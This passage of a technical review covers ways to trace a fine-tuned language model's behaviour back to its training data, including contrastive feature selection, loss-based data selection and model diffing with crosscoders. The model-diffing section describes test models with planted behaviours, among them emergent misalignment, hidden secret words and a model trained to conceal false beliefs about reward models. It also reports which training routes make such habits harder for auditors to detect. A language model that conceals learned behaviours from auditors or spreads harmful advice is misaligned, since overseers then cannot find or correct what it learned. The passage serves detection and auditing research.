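The theorem gives a lower bound on the information the selected features carry about $s$, the variation of interest. Stage two raises the first term on the right, which is the information the features add about a sample beyond what the code provides. Stage one raises the second term, which is the information the code provides about a sample when $s$ is known. This term can't go much above $H(z)$, so the second and third terms nearly cancel if the code captures almost all of the background variation. Suppose $\tau$ is zero, the background variation amounts to 10 bits, and the selected features add 3 bits to the code. If the code captures all 10 bits, the features must carry at least 3 bits about $s$. If it captures only 8, the guarantee falls to 1 bit,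 because 2 of the 3 bits the features add might describe background variation that the code missed.

The most important assumption is that $s$ and $z$ are nearly independent. They must also be nearly independent given $a$ or given $b$, which the training procedure doesn't ensure. Together, $s$ and $z$ must also almost determine the sample, and the sample and either one of them must almost determine the other.

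To see why independence matters, suppose the patients with one subtype of a disease are mostly old and those with another are mostly young. A code that records age already reveals much about the subtype, so stage two is unlikely to select features that show it. Weinberger and colleagues acknowledge that CFS can fail in this way. The same could happen in a language model if a new behaviour builds on an old one.

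The theorem also describes a simplified version of the method. It assumes that the variables are discrete and that stage one has background data for many values of $s$, when there is normally data for only one. CFS minimises squared error, which is related to mutual information but not equivalent to it. Weinberger and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to separate the stages, and they accept that it may not describe the algorithm perfectly.

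### Why joint training leaks

Earlier contrastive neural networks trained on both groups at once. In CFS, this would mean minimising the sum of the two objectives, so foreground samples would also adjust the encoder. Training could then reduce the error on a digit image either by opening a gate on a useful pixel or by adjusting the encoder to represent the digit. It would favour the encoder, because only open gates incur a penalty. The code would then capture the variation of interest, leaving little for the selected features to add.

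Weinberger, Beebe-Wang and Lee (2022), in *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, had already measured such leakage in two jointly trained models, which give each sample one code for shared variation and another for variation found only in the foreground. In one test, the foreground was photographs of celebrities wearing glasses or caps, and the background was photographs of celebrities wearing neither. A classifier could predict which accessory a person wore from the shared code, which should have carried no information about it, with 81% accuracy for one model and 83% for the other. Accuracy was lower with the code meant to capture the accessory, at 75% and 79%. The same reversal occurred with gut cells from infected mice.

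The 2022 paper added penalties that make the shared codes similar in both groups and keep the other code near a fixed value for background samples. With the photographs, this reduced the accuracy of predictions from the shared code to 58%. With cells from leukaemia patients, the accuracy was still 76%, just below the better earlier model's 77%.

CFS avoids the problem by never training the encoder on foreground data, but this doesn't guarantee that the code is free of foreground-specific information. If a feature is zero in every background sample, stage one leaves the weights connecting it to the encoder at their random starting values. The feature can then alter the code when it is active in the foreground. This might happen with many latents in a sparse dictionary if they were inactive in the base model.

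### Digits and biomedical data

Weinberger and colleagues compared three versions of CFS. One used the two separate stages, and another trained everything jointly. The third also trained in a single run but blocked foreground samples from updating the encoder. They also tested two unsupervised methods, which used only the foreground samples, and two supervised methods, stochastic gates and LassoNet, which were trained to distinguish foreground from background.

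The first test used a harder version of the digits on grass, with all ten digits and grass at twice the digits' amplitude. Each group had 48,000 training images. Each method selected 20 pixels, and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then predicted the digit from those pixels alone. Weinberger and colleagues measured its accuracy on 12,000 new images and averaged the results over five random seeds.

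The two-stage version and the version with blocked updates were about equally accurate, and both beat all four rival methods, including when the number of pixels or the strength of the grass was changed. The jointly trained version selected worse pixels and didn't always beat the rivals. The size of the code made little difference. Two-stage CFS selected pixels around the centre of the image, where the digits are, while one of the unsupervised methods selected pixels too far from the centre for any digit to reach.

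The other four tests used biomedical data. Each foreground contained known subgroups. The feature selection methods didn't use the subgroup labels, which the random forest then had to predict.

| Data | Foreground samples | Background samples | Features | Subgroups to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse protein | 555, from mice with Down syndrome | 135, from untreated healthy mice | 77 | Shock therapy, the drug memantine, both or neither |
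| Gut infection | 4,481 cells from infected mice | 3,240 cells from healthy mice | 15,215 | *Salmonella* or parasitic worm |
| Leukaemia | 12,399 cells from two patients | 4,457 cells from two healthy people | 12,079 | Before or after a transplant |
| Gene knockout | 18,343 cancer cells with a disabled gene | 2,386 unaltered cells | 18,649 | Three clusters of knockouts with similar effects |

The two versions that kept foreground data from affecting the encoder's training again beat the rival methods, while joint training was inconsistent and sometimes did worse than the rivals. The findings also held with two other kinds of classifier. Unlike the real-data tests of contrastive CUR, these tests had known answers.

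Weinberger and colleagues tested how much the background contributed by repeating stage two on the mouse data with an untrained encoder that had random weights. The table gives the accuracy of the random forest. Stochastic gates was the strongest rival method.

| Proteins selected | Two-stage CFS | CFS with an untrained encoder | Stochastic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.918 | 0.923 |
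| 15 | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| 20 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| 30 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

With 5 or 10 proteins, most of the advantage over stochastic gates disappeared when the encoder was untrained, so the advantage came mainly from the background data rather than the network's design. With 20 or more, the choice of method hardly mattered. The test set had only 111 samples, so a difference of 0.009 corresponds to about one sample.

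A small background was enough here. With 5 proteins, accuracy rose from 0.902 with 10 background samples to 0.920 with 30 and 0.934 with 50, then stayed at about that level up to the full 135. Data with thousands of features might need many more background samples.

### Telling the groups apart

The most important result for comparing two models is that the supervised methods selected worse features. Training a classifier to distinguish foreground from background, the obvious way to find what is new in the foreground, selects the features that best separate the two groups. Those features may reveal little about how the foreground samples differ from one another.

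In the digit images, stochastic gates selected pixels clustered in only part of the area that digits cover. A few of these pixels may be enough to show that an image contains a digit, but telling a 3 from an 8 requires pixels from several places.

An invented example shows why the two goals differ. Feature A is 0 in every background sample and 5 in every foreground sample. Feature B is 0 in every background sample and half of the foreground samples, and 2 in the remaining foreground samples. A classifier needs only A, which separates the groups perfectly. In CFS, the network $f$ trains only on foreground samples, so it can learn to output 5 for A without receiving A as input. Opening the gate for A therefore wouldn't reduce the error, but opening the gate for B would, unless the code already revealed B.

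In the gut infection data, Weinberger and colleagues selected 20 genes with CFS and 20 with stochastic gates. Both lists included genes involved in inflammation and defence, such as *Cd74* and *Reg3g*. The genes that only stochastic gates selected, such as *Lgals9* and *Krt19*, differed between infected and healthy cells but showed no notable pattern among the infected ones.

CFS instead selected several genes typical of enterocytes, including *Apoa1* and *Fabp1*, which were more active in the *Salmonella* infection than in the worm infection. This was partly because *Salmonella* increases the number of enterocytes, but the genes had also become more active in other cell types, a change the original study of the data hadn't reported.

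Suppose fine-tuning shifted one entry of a model's activations by the same amount on every text. A classifier would quickly learn to use this entry to distinguish the fine-tuned model from the base model perfectly. But the shift wouldn't help rank the training examples, because it would be the same for all of them. CFS would tend instead to select entries that vary between texts, which are more useful for ranking. However, a constant shift might itself cause the new behaviour, and CFS could then miss the most important change.

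### CFS against contrastive CUR

Hawke and colleagues call CFS a nonlinear counterpart of contrastive CUR. CFS is the neural method that found foreground-only features more slowly than contrastive CUR in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. That simulation generated its data from a linear formula, so a neural network had little chance to show an advantage. The scoring also counted every feature with some foreground-only variation, even when several carried similar information. CFS is designed to avoid selecting such overlapping features, because a second feature that $f$ can predict from the first adds little.

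The mouse data are less favourable to CFS. Unlike Weinberger and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues included treated mice without Down syndrome. One protein that CFS selected, *Dyrk1a*, differed clearly between the treated mice and the controls but hardly at all between the two kinds of treated mice. Another, *Trka*, differed very little between any of the groups. These proteins may have varied among the treated mice for some other reason, but they show that CFS doesn't always select features that distinguish the subgroups an investigator cares about.

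CFS also selects only features, so a developer would need another step, such as the row step of contrastive CUR, to find training examples from them. That step would carry the same risk of ranking odd examples above typical ones.

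## Which matrices to compare when the groups are two models

In a medical study, the two matrices are usually obvious, one for the patients and one for the controls. A developer who wants to explain a fine-tuned model has to choose the matrices, because either the models or the texts can differ between the groups. Three comparisons seem workable.

| Comparison | Foreground rows | Background rows | Columns |
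|---|---|---|---|
| Same texts, two models | Texts read by the fine-tuned model | The same texts read by the base model | Activation entries or latents |
| Two sets of texts, one model | Fine-tuning examples read by the base model | Reference texts read by the base model | Activation entries or latents |
| Losses or gradients, two models | Training examples scored by the fine-tuned model | The same examples scored by the base model | A single loss, or one gradient entry per weight |

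No one appears to have published an application of contrastive CUR to any of these yet. Researchers have applied contrastive PCA and the variance ratio to language models, but to find directions in the activations rather than training examples.

### The same texts read by two models

The columns of the two matrices match because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little. Entry 500 of an activation therefore means roughly the same thing in both models, which wouldn't be true of two models trained separately.

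*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published use, comparing instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The researchers ran 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matching length through both versions. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token, centred each model's matrix separately, and ran contrastive PCA with the tuned model as the foreground. In the four main models, they fitted directions on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half, where the harmful and harmless prompts lay 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations apart. The choice of token made a large difference in a check on five models, where the largest separation was about 0.2 at the first token and between 2.8 and 7.4 at the last.

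A developer looking for an unknown change would find this harder to copy. Lee and colleagues set the penalty $\alpha$ to 100, choosing it from eight values by how well a classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer who doesn't know what changed has no such labels. A penalty that high also strongly favours directions in which the base model's activations hardly vary, and 1,000 prompts leave many such directions when the activations have several thousand entries.

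Lee and colleagues also removed directions from the activations while the models responded to harmful requests. In four of six models, removing at least one of the tested directions clearly reduced refusals. The most effective direction came from ordinary PCA in one of the four, and from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests in two. In the fourth, both of these directions and the contrastive one worked. Comparing with the base model therefore gave no clear advantage in finding what controls refusal.

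To flag training examples, a developer could use them as the texts. The row step would then pick the examples on which the fine-tuned model's activations are most prominent. Alternatively, the developer could find a direction using other texts and then score the training examples along it.

Unlike in case-control studies, each row in this comparison also has a partner in the other matrix. Contrastive methods ignore this pairing, so shuffling the rows of the base model's matrix would leave every contrastive score unchanged. Hawke and colleagues define the problem for groups that need not be paired. A developer can use the pairing by subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for each text. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applied ordinary PCA to such differences and tested whether adding the resulting direction to a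 model's activations could reproduce the fine-tuned behaviour.

### The training set against a reference corpus

A developer can also leave out the fine-tuned model and run the base model on both the fine-tuning set and a collection of reference texts. The developer can do this before any training, but it only shows what is distinctive about the data, not what a model would learn from them. If a dataset contains bad advice and odd punctuation, both may stand out, even if only the advice would change the model's behaviour.

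Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* to stop models from losing earlier abilities during fine-tuning. They ran the pretrained model on data for the new task and on a sample that stood in for its pretraining data. They then looked for the directions with the highest ratio of task variation to pretraining variation, without centring either matrix. Changing the weights along those directions should help with the new task and do little damage to old knowledge, so their training procedure damps updates along the other directions. They didn't need to score each training example along the high-ratio directions, which would take one more step.

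For developers who can't obtain the pretraining data, Kim and colleagues also propose generating the reference texts with the pretrained model, starting from an empty prompt.

The choice of reference texts largely determines what stands out. If a developer compares the 5,900 examples of bad career advice with general text, variation in industry, seniority and type of workplace problem could dominate the result, because general text mostly doesn't vary in these ways. With good career advice as the reference, this variation would largely cancel out.

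An unbalanced topic can badly distort a direction, as an experiment within a single model shows. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors that bring out a concept when added to a model's activations. They deliberately took about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. A vector based only on differences between averages then pointed largely towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%. When they kept only the part of the vector in directions where the target concept varied more than the other concepts, the similarity to the topic was 0.07, and the method kept 88% of the score it achieved with balanced topics.

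This filter uses the same kind of subtraction as contrastive PCA. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) uses both subtraction and the ratio, again to find directions within one model.

### Losses and gradients under two models

The oldest comparison uses losses, which measure how poorly a model predicts a text. Each example has one loss per model, so there is no matrix to decompose and the contrast is the difference between the two losses.

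Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, used it to find useful sentences in a large general collection. They trained one small language model on the kind of text they wanted, $I$, and another on a random sample of the collection, $N$. They scored each sentence $s$ by

$$H_I(s)-H_N(s),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy per word, a standard form of loss. A low score means that the first model predicts the sentence unusually well compared with the second. By Bayes' rule, a low score also suggests that the sentence belongs to whatever part of the collection resembles the wanted text. The method therefore measures enrichment.

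In their experiment, the wanted text was the proceedings of the European Parliament, and the collection was 133 million sentences of news. They trained a new model on each selection and measured its perplexity on unseen proceedings. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| How they selected the news sentences | Share of the news text kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 135 |
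| Loss under the parliamentary model alone | 36% | 124 |
| Estimated effect of removing the sentence | 21% | 111 |
| Difference between the two losses | Under 7% | 101 |

Adding a background model improved the selection considerably. One reason, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), is that a single model tends to favour phrases that are common everywhere, such as "okay". The survey found that methods of this type were still the most popular for selecting text from a particular field. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) applies the score with a modern pretrained model.

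The third row of the table is an early influence estimate, which measures how well a model would predict the parliamentary text if the sentence were missing from its training data. Enrichment did better here, but the influence estimate came from a model that only counted single words, so the result is weak evidence about influence estimates in general.

Dividing the difference in log probability by the number of words was essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the total difference had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, while the difference per word had almost none. Without the division, the method mostly selected very short sentences and did no better than random selection.

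Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, points out two other weaknesses. If both collections come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the method can't rank them. The selected sentences also may not cover all of the wanted text, because the method scores each sentence separately.

A developer could replace the parliamentary model with the fine-tuned model and the news model with the base model. But Moore and Lewis's parliamentary model scored sentences it hadn't trained on, while the fine-tuned model would score its own training examples. Its loss may have fallen most on examples it memorised, such as those with unusual names, whether or not they affected its behaviour elsewhere.

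*Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), a successor, suggests a way around this. Its method adapts a model to a small sample of the target task, then scores training examples by how much their loss falls. To trace a bad behaviour, a developer could use examples of it, such as harmful answers about relationships, as the target sample and score the original training examples.

This version has a closer connection to influence. Let $z$ be a training example and $q$ an example of the behaviour, with losses $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(q)$. A small training step on $q$, with learning rate $\eta$, lowers the loss on $z$ by approximately

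$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}\nabla\ell(q).$$

The expression stays the same if $z$ and $q$ are swapped, so a step on $z$ would lower the loss on $q$ by the same amount. The fall in a training example's loss therefore estimates how much training on it would promote the behaviour. The symmetry holds only for small steps from the same starting point, and long training on the target sample would weaken it.

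Raw differences also depend on how hard an example was for the base model. *AIR* (2025), which selects examples for training models to reason, therefore divides the difference in loss between two versions of a model by the base model's loss. It still mostly compares examples within the same field, because losses in different fields aren't comparable.

Gradients contain more information than losses, since each example gives a row of numbers, one for each weight. But contrastive CUR would be much less appealing here, because only the rows it selects would be easy to interpret. Its columns would be individual weights, or random mixtures of weights if the developer had compressed the gradients first, and neither is readable in the way that a gene or a latent often is.

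### When fine-tuning shifts every activation equally

The remaining arguments are derived from the definitions and are not published findings about contrastive CUR on language models. They concern problems that could mislead a developer even if the software worked as intended.

If fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to the activation for every text, the average activation also moves by $c$. Centring each model's matrix separately therefore removes $c$ and makes the two matrices identical. Their covariance matrices are also identical, so the variance ratio is 1 in every direction. A method based on covariance can't detect the change, even if $c$ is the entire cause of the new behaviour.

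The software would still return an answer, which a developer could mistake for an effect of fine-tuning. Let $C$ be the shared covariance matrix. Contrastive PCA would analyse $(1-\alpha)C$, which gives the base model's leading components if $\alpha$ is below 1 and its least variable directions if $\alpha$ is above 1. Contrastive CUR would give each feature a score of $l/(l+\varepsilon)$, where $l$ is its leverage in both models. This score rises with $l$, so the method would select the same features as ordinary CUR on the base model.

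Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They found that fine-tuning a single layer often amounted to adding a vector along nearly the same line, whether or not the text resembled the training data. If the vector's length varies between texts, centring does not remove that variation, so a covariance method may detect it.

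Measuring from a common centre does not restore the contrast when there are only two groups. Xenos and colleagues subtract the average of all their groups' averages, so a group's distance from the centre counts as part of its variation. This works for them because they compare several concepts. With two groups, the centre lies halfway between the averages, and each group is $c/2$ away from it, in opposite directions. Variation depends on squared distances, so both groups gain the same amount, which cancels when they are compared.

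Subtracting the base model's average from both matrices avoids this. It adds $\lVert c\rVert^2$ to the foreground's variation along the shift and leaves the background's unchanged. If the base model's variance along that direction is 4 and the shift has length 6, the ratio of foreground to background variation becomes $(4+36)/4=10$ instead of 1.

But finding the shift wouldn't help rank the training examples, since any differences between the rows come from how the base model already processed the texts. The developer would need a separate score, such as how strongly each example expresses the trait that the shift represents.

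The same problem can arise when comparing a training set with a reference corpus. If every training example gives equally bad advice, the badness shifts the average, and centring removes that shift. The remaining differences between examples may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

### Leverage and surprise

In linear regression, a textbook formula gives the exact effect of deleting one data point. Let $h$ be the point's leverage and $e$ its residual, the difference between its actual value and the value that the regression fits. Deleting the point changes its own fitted value by

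$$\frac{h\,e}{1-h}.$$

| Leverage $h$ | Residual $e$ | Change in the fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 4.95 |

Leverage alone therefore doesn't make a point influential. In the first row, the point has high leverage but lies exactly where a fit to the other points predicts, so deleting it doesn't change the fit. Contrastive CUR calculates a form of leverage but has no equivalent of the residual, so it could flag a training example that stands out but taught the model nothing new.

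The last row shows that a small residual can also mislead. A regression fitted without the point would have an error of $e/(1-h)$ on it, which is 5 here, but including the point pulls the fit so strongly towards it that the residual is only 0.05. To judge how surprising a training example was, a developer should therefore use a model that hasn't seen it. The base model qualifies as long as the example wasn't in its own training data. Multiplying an example's leverage by its loss under the base model would be a crude but easy correction.

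Gradient methods show a related effect. Yu and colleagues note that the gradient of the usual training loss contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. This factor behaves like a residual. Once fine-tuning has taught the model a fact, $p$ is close to 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes, even on the words that taught the fact. When they dropped the factor from TRAK and ran a retraining test on a separate benchmark of facts, removing the largest number of documents lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8%.

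The formula also covers only the point's own fitted value, whereas a developer usually cares about behaviour on other prompts. For another input $x_*$, the change in the prediction is

$$x_*^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\;\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the deleted point and $X$ contains all the points. The first factor can be zero even when $h_i$ and $e_i$ are both large. A training example might, for instance, have a strong effect on how a model formats tables and none on whether it gives harmful advice. Leverage scores don't involve the behaviour of interest at all, so they can't distinguish the two.

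### One odd example and a thousand ordinary ones

Suppose 1,000 training examples each have size 1 along some direction, and one odd example has size 10. With a single direction, an example's leverage is its squared size divided by the sum of all the squared sizes, which is $1{,}000\times 1^2+10^2=1{,}100$. The odd example scores $100/1{,}100=0.091$, and each ordinary example scores 0.0009. The odd example's score is 100 times higher than any other, although the ordinary examples together account for 91% of the sum.

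Deleting the top of this list probably wouldn't solve the developer's problem, because most of the pattern would remain in the data and the model could learn it again from the other thousand examples.

Favouring rare examples is useful for some purposes. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) repeatedly adds the texts with the highest leverage relative to those already chosen, which gives more weight to underrepresented kinds of content. *ScalSelect* (2026) uses leverage to choose a small set of examples that captures the main structure of a larger one. Neither method uses a background group, and both are meant to build a good training set rather than explain a behaviour.

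Repetition also hides influence in the regression formula. Suppose fifty identical points each have a leverage of 0.018 and a residual of 0.2. Deleting one changes the fitted value by less than 0.004, because the other 49 hold it in place. For $n$ identical points deleted together, the change is

$$\frac{n\,h\,e}{1-n\,h},$$

which here gives $0.9\times 0.2/0.1=1.8$, almost 500 times as much. Fifty separate scores close to zero can therefore conceal a large joint effect.

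Attribution methods built for language models also do worse when many documents teach the same fact. Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents that taught each invented fact from 1 to 50 and measured what share of the correct documents appeared at the top of each method's ranking. The share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, another gradient method.

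Scoring groups of similar examples would reverse the order in the first illustration. If the developer adds up the leverage within each group, the thousand ordinary examples score 0.91 and the odd one still scores 0.091. But a sum favours large groups, even if their text is irrelevant. When both models have processed the same texts, the developer can correct for this by dividing a group's share of the leverage in the fine-tuned model by its share in the base model.

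Groups also make direct tests practical. If a developer sorted the career advice into 50 groups, removing each group in turn would take only 50 training runs. But the groups have to match what the model learns from the examples. If the developer sorts the advice by industry and the model learns the same disregard for safety from every group, removing any one of them may still change very little.

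## Internal features that separate a fine-tuned model from its base

To explain a change in behaviour, a developer can find what changed inside the model and then look for the training examples responsible. Researchers have made much more progress on the first step. They usually run the same texts through the fine-tuned and base models and compare the activations, an approach called model diffing.

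### Test models with a planted behaviour

To check a diffing method, researchers need a model whose change they already know, so they fine-tune models to have a chosen behaviour and call the results model organisms. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) used 33 of them, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

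| Type | Number | Training data | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that treat the facts as true | Believing, for example, that cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports | Harmful answers on other subjects too |
| Taboo | 6 | A word-guessing game | Giving hints about a secret word without revealing it |
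| Subliminal learning | 1 | Sequences of numbers | A preference for cats |

Each model was fine-tuned on narrow data, in which all the examples shared a subject or format. Real training data is usually more varied, so a method may do better on these models than it would in practice.

### Averaging the difference on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues treated the aim of the fine-tuning as unknown and didn't use the fine-tuning data to find it. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models and recorded the middle layer's activation at each of the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference over the $N$ texts:

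$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right).$$

Here $h_j^{\text{ft}}$ and $h_j^{\text{base}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models. This average detects a shift that is the same on every text, which a comparison of covariances would miss.

Two existing tools translate the resulting vectors into tokens. The logit lens treats a vector as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the tokens it would make more likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats each of several words, so the model tends to output the word that the vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had no particular connection with finance. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to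 the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training.

Minder and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned models by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations as the models generated text. When they asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and buying high-growth stocks. They call the whole procedure the activation difference lens.

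The results were judged by how well an agent based on GPT-5 could use them to work out the aim of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. A second language model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that it had identified the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Test models with a grade of at least 2 | Test models with a grade of at least 4 |
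|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped a great deal, but mainly in identifying the subject of the training data. A developer who already knows that the data was career advice would learn little from an answer graded 2.

Newer tools can describe activation differences in sentences. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a network that turns an activation into a written description, from which a second network must reconstruct the activation. The descriptions of activation differences named the secret word for most of the taboo models. On emergent misalignment, the method beat an agent that had only chat access, but not the best diffing methods.

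### Why the trace is so easy to read

The test models were fine-tuned from chat models, which had been trained from pretrained models. Minder and colleagues normally used the chat model as the background. For five sets of false facts, they also tried the pretrained model, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The trace became fainter, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly. A developer without access to the immediate predecessor might therefore be able to use an older model instead.

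The same result suggests that narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually strong trace, since the agent could still read it among all the changes from chat training. The researchers found little or no readable trace from ordinary chat training alone.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models, so the direction had been useful there. The loss on unrelated text fell in two of the three, so in those models the direction had been making predictions on that text worse.

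Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace, as this explanation would predict. Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. In one Llama model, the first 4,000 texts nearly eliminated the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, adjusting the training so that models with the same planted habit showed it about equally often. The habits were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They then tried to identify each habit with several tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an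 equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle clearly less accurate twice, clearly more accurate twice, and made little difference in the other four. Diluting the data therefore doesn't reliably hide a habit if the model still learns it equally well.

The training method mattered more. In one version, the researchers built the habit into the preference data from the model's original training, which contains pairs of better and worse answers. This is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice, and the habit was often among the hardest to detect in the resulting models. Habits were also hard to detect in models that learned them from another model's answers, where oracle accuracy averaged 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may be easier to detect partly because its data has an unnatural style. If so,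 some of what diffing methods find reflects how the training data was written rather than the habit it taught.

### Comparing the outputs instead

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' scores for every possible next token, rather than their activations. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, it lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, typically 100, and then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every tested mixture of fine-tuning and ordinary training data, from no ordinary data to twice as much ordinary data as fine-tuning data.

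Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Reward models score answers during training. The top tokens included "chocolate", which matches a belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. Kocher and colleagues connect the tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. This count may be too high, because they matched the tokens against a list they already had, and some matches rely on common words such as "math" and "Tech".

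The results depended on the choice of texts. Spanish or multilingual texts brought up names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Ordinary English web text hadn't revealed this belief. A developer looking for an unknown behaviour may therefore need several kinds of text.

### Crosscoders

An average difference can combine several changes in one vector. A crosscoder, the sparse dictionary for two models introduced earlier, tries to separate them. It describes each text $x$ by the activity $f_j(x)$ of many latents and rebuilds both models' activations from the same description:

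$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{ft}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{ft}}+b^{\text{ft}}.$$

Each latent has one activity but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{ft}}$, and the vectors $b$ are constants. Training reduces the errors in both sums while keeping most latents inactive on any given text. If a latent's two directions have similar lengths, the models share it. If its base direction has almost no length, the latent appears to be specific to the fine-tuned model. A common measure of this is

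$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a latent found only in the fine-tuned model, 0.5 for one of equal length in both, and 0 for one found only in the base model.

### Latents that only appear to be new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), some of whom later worked on the activation difference lens, showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this measure can mislead. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that appeared specific to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the pretrained model.

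The cause was the penalty that keeps latents inactive. The standard version, known as an L1 penalty, adds a cost of

$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\right)$$

for each latent, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the base model's activation and one of length 2 to the fine-tuned model's. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty shortens each contribution by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=2$, the lengths become 0 and 1. The measure $\Delta_j$ is then 1, although the true lengths would give 0.75. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

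The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate latents, one for each model. The crosscoder may therefore represent a shared concept twice, and each copy will look specific to one model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling and found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Contrastive CUR can make a similar mistake when a feature's background leverage is close to zero, and a larger $\varepsilon$ guards against it. In the crosscoder, training may have wrongly set the length of a concept's base direction to zero even though the concept is clearly present in the background. Adding a constant to the denominator wouldn't correct this, so an analyst has to check the base model's activations. The measure $\Delta_j$ can also overrate weak features, because it equals 1 for any latent with no base direction, however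 short its fine-tuned direction is.

Minder and colleagues developed a check that does go back to the activations. For each suspicious latent, they found the multiple $\beta$ of its fine-tuned direction that best explained the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

They did the same for the fine-tuned model and divided the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent really is specific to the fine-tuned model, while a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it.

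They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalize length, and two copies of a concept take up two places instead of one. With this change, most of the latents that appeared specific to the chat model passed the check.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these latents affected behaviour by adding them to the pretrained model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ from each crosscoder and compared the top and bottom halves. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of an answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom.

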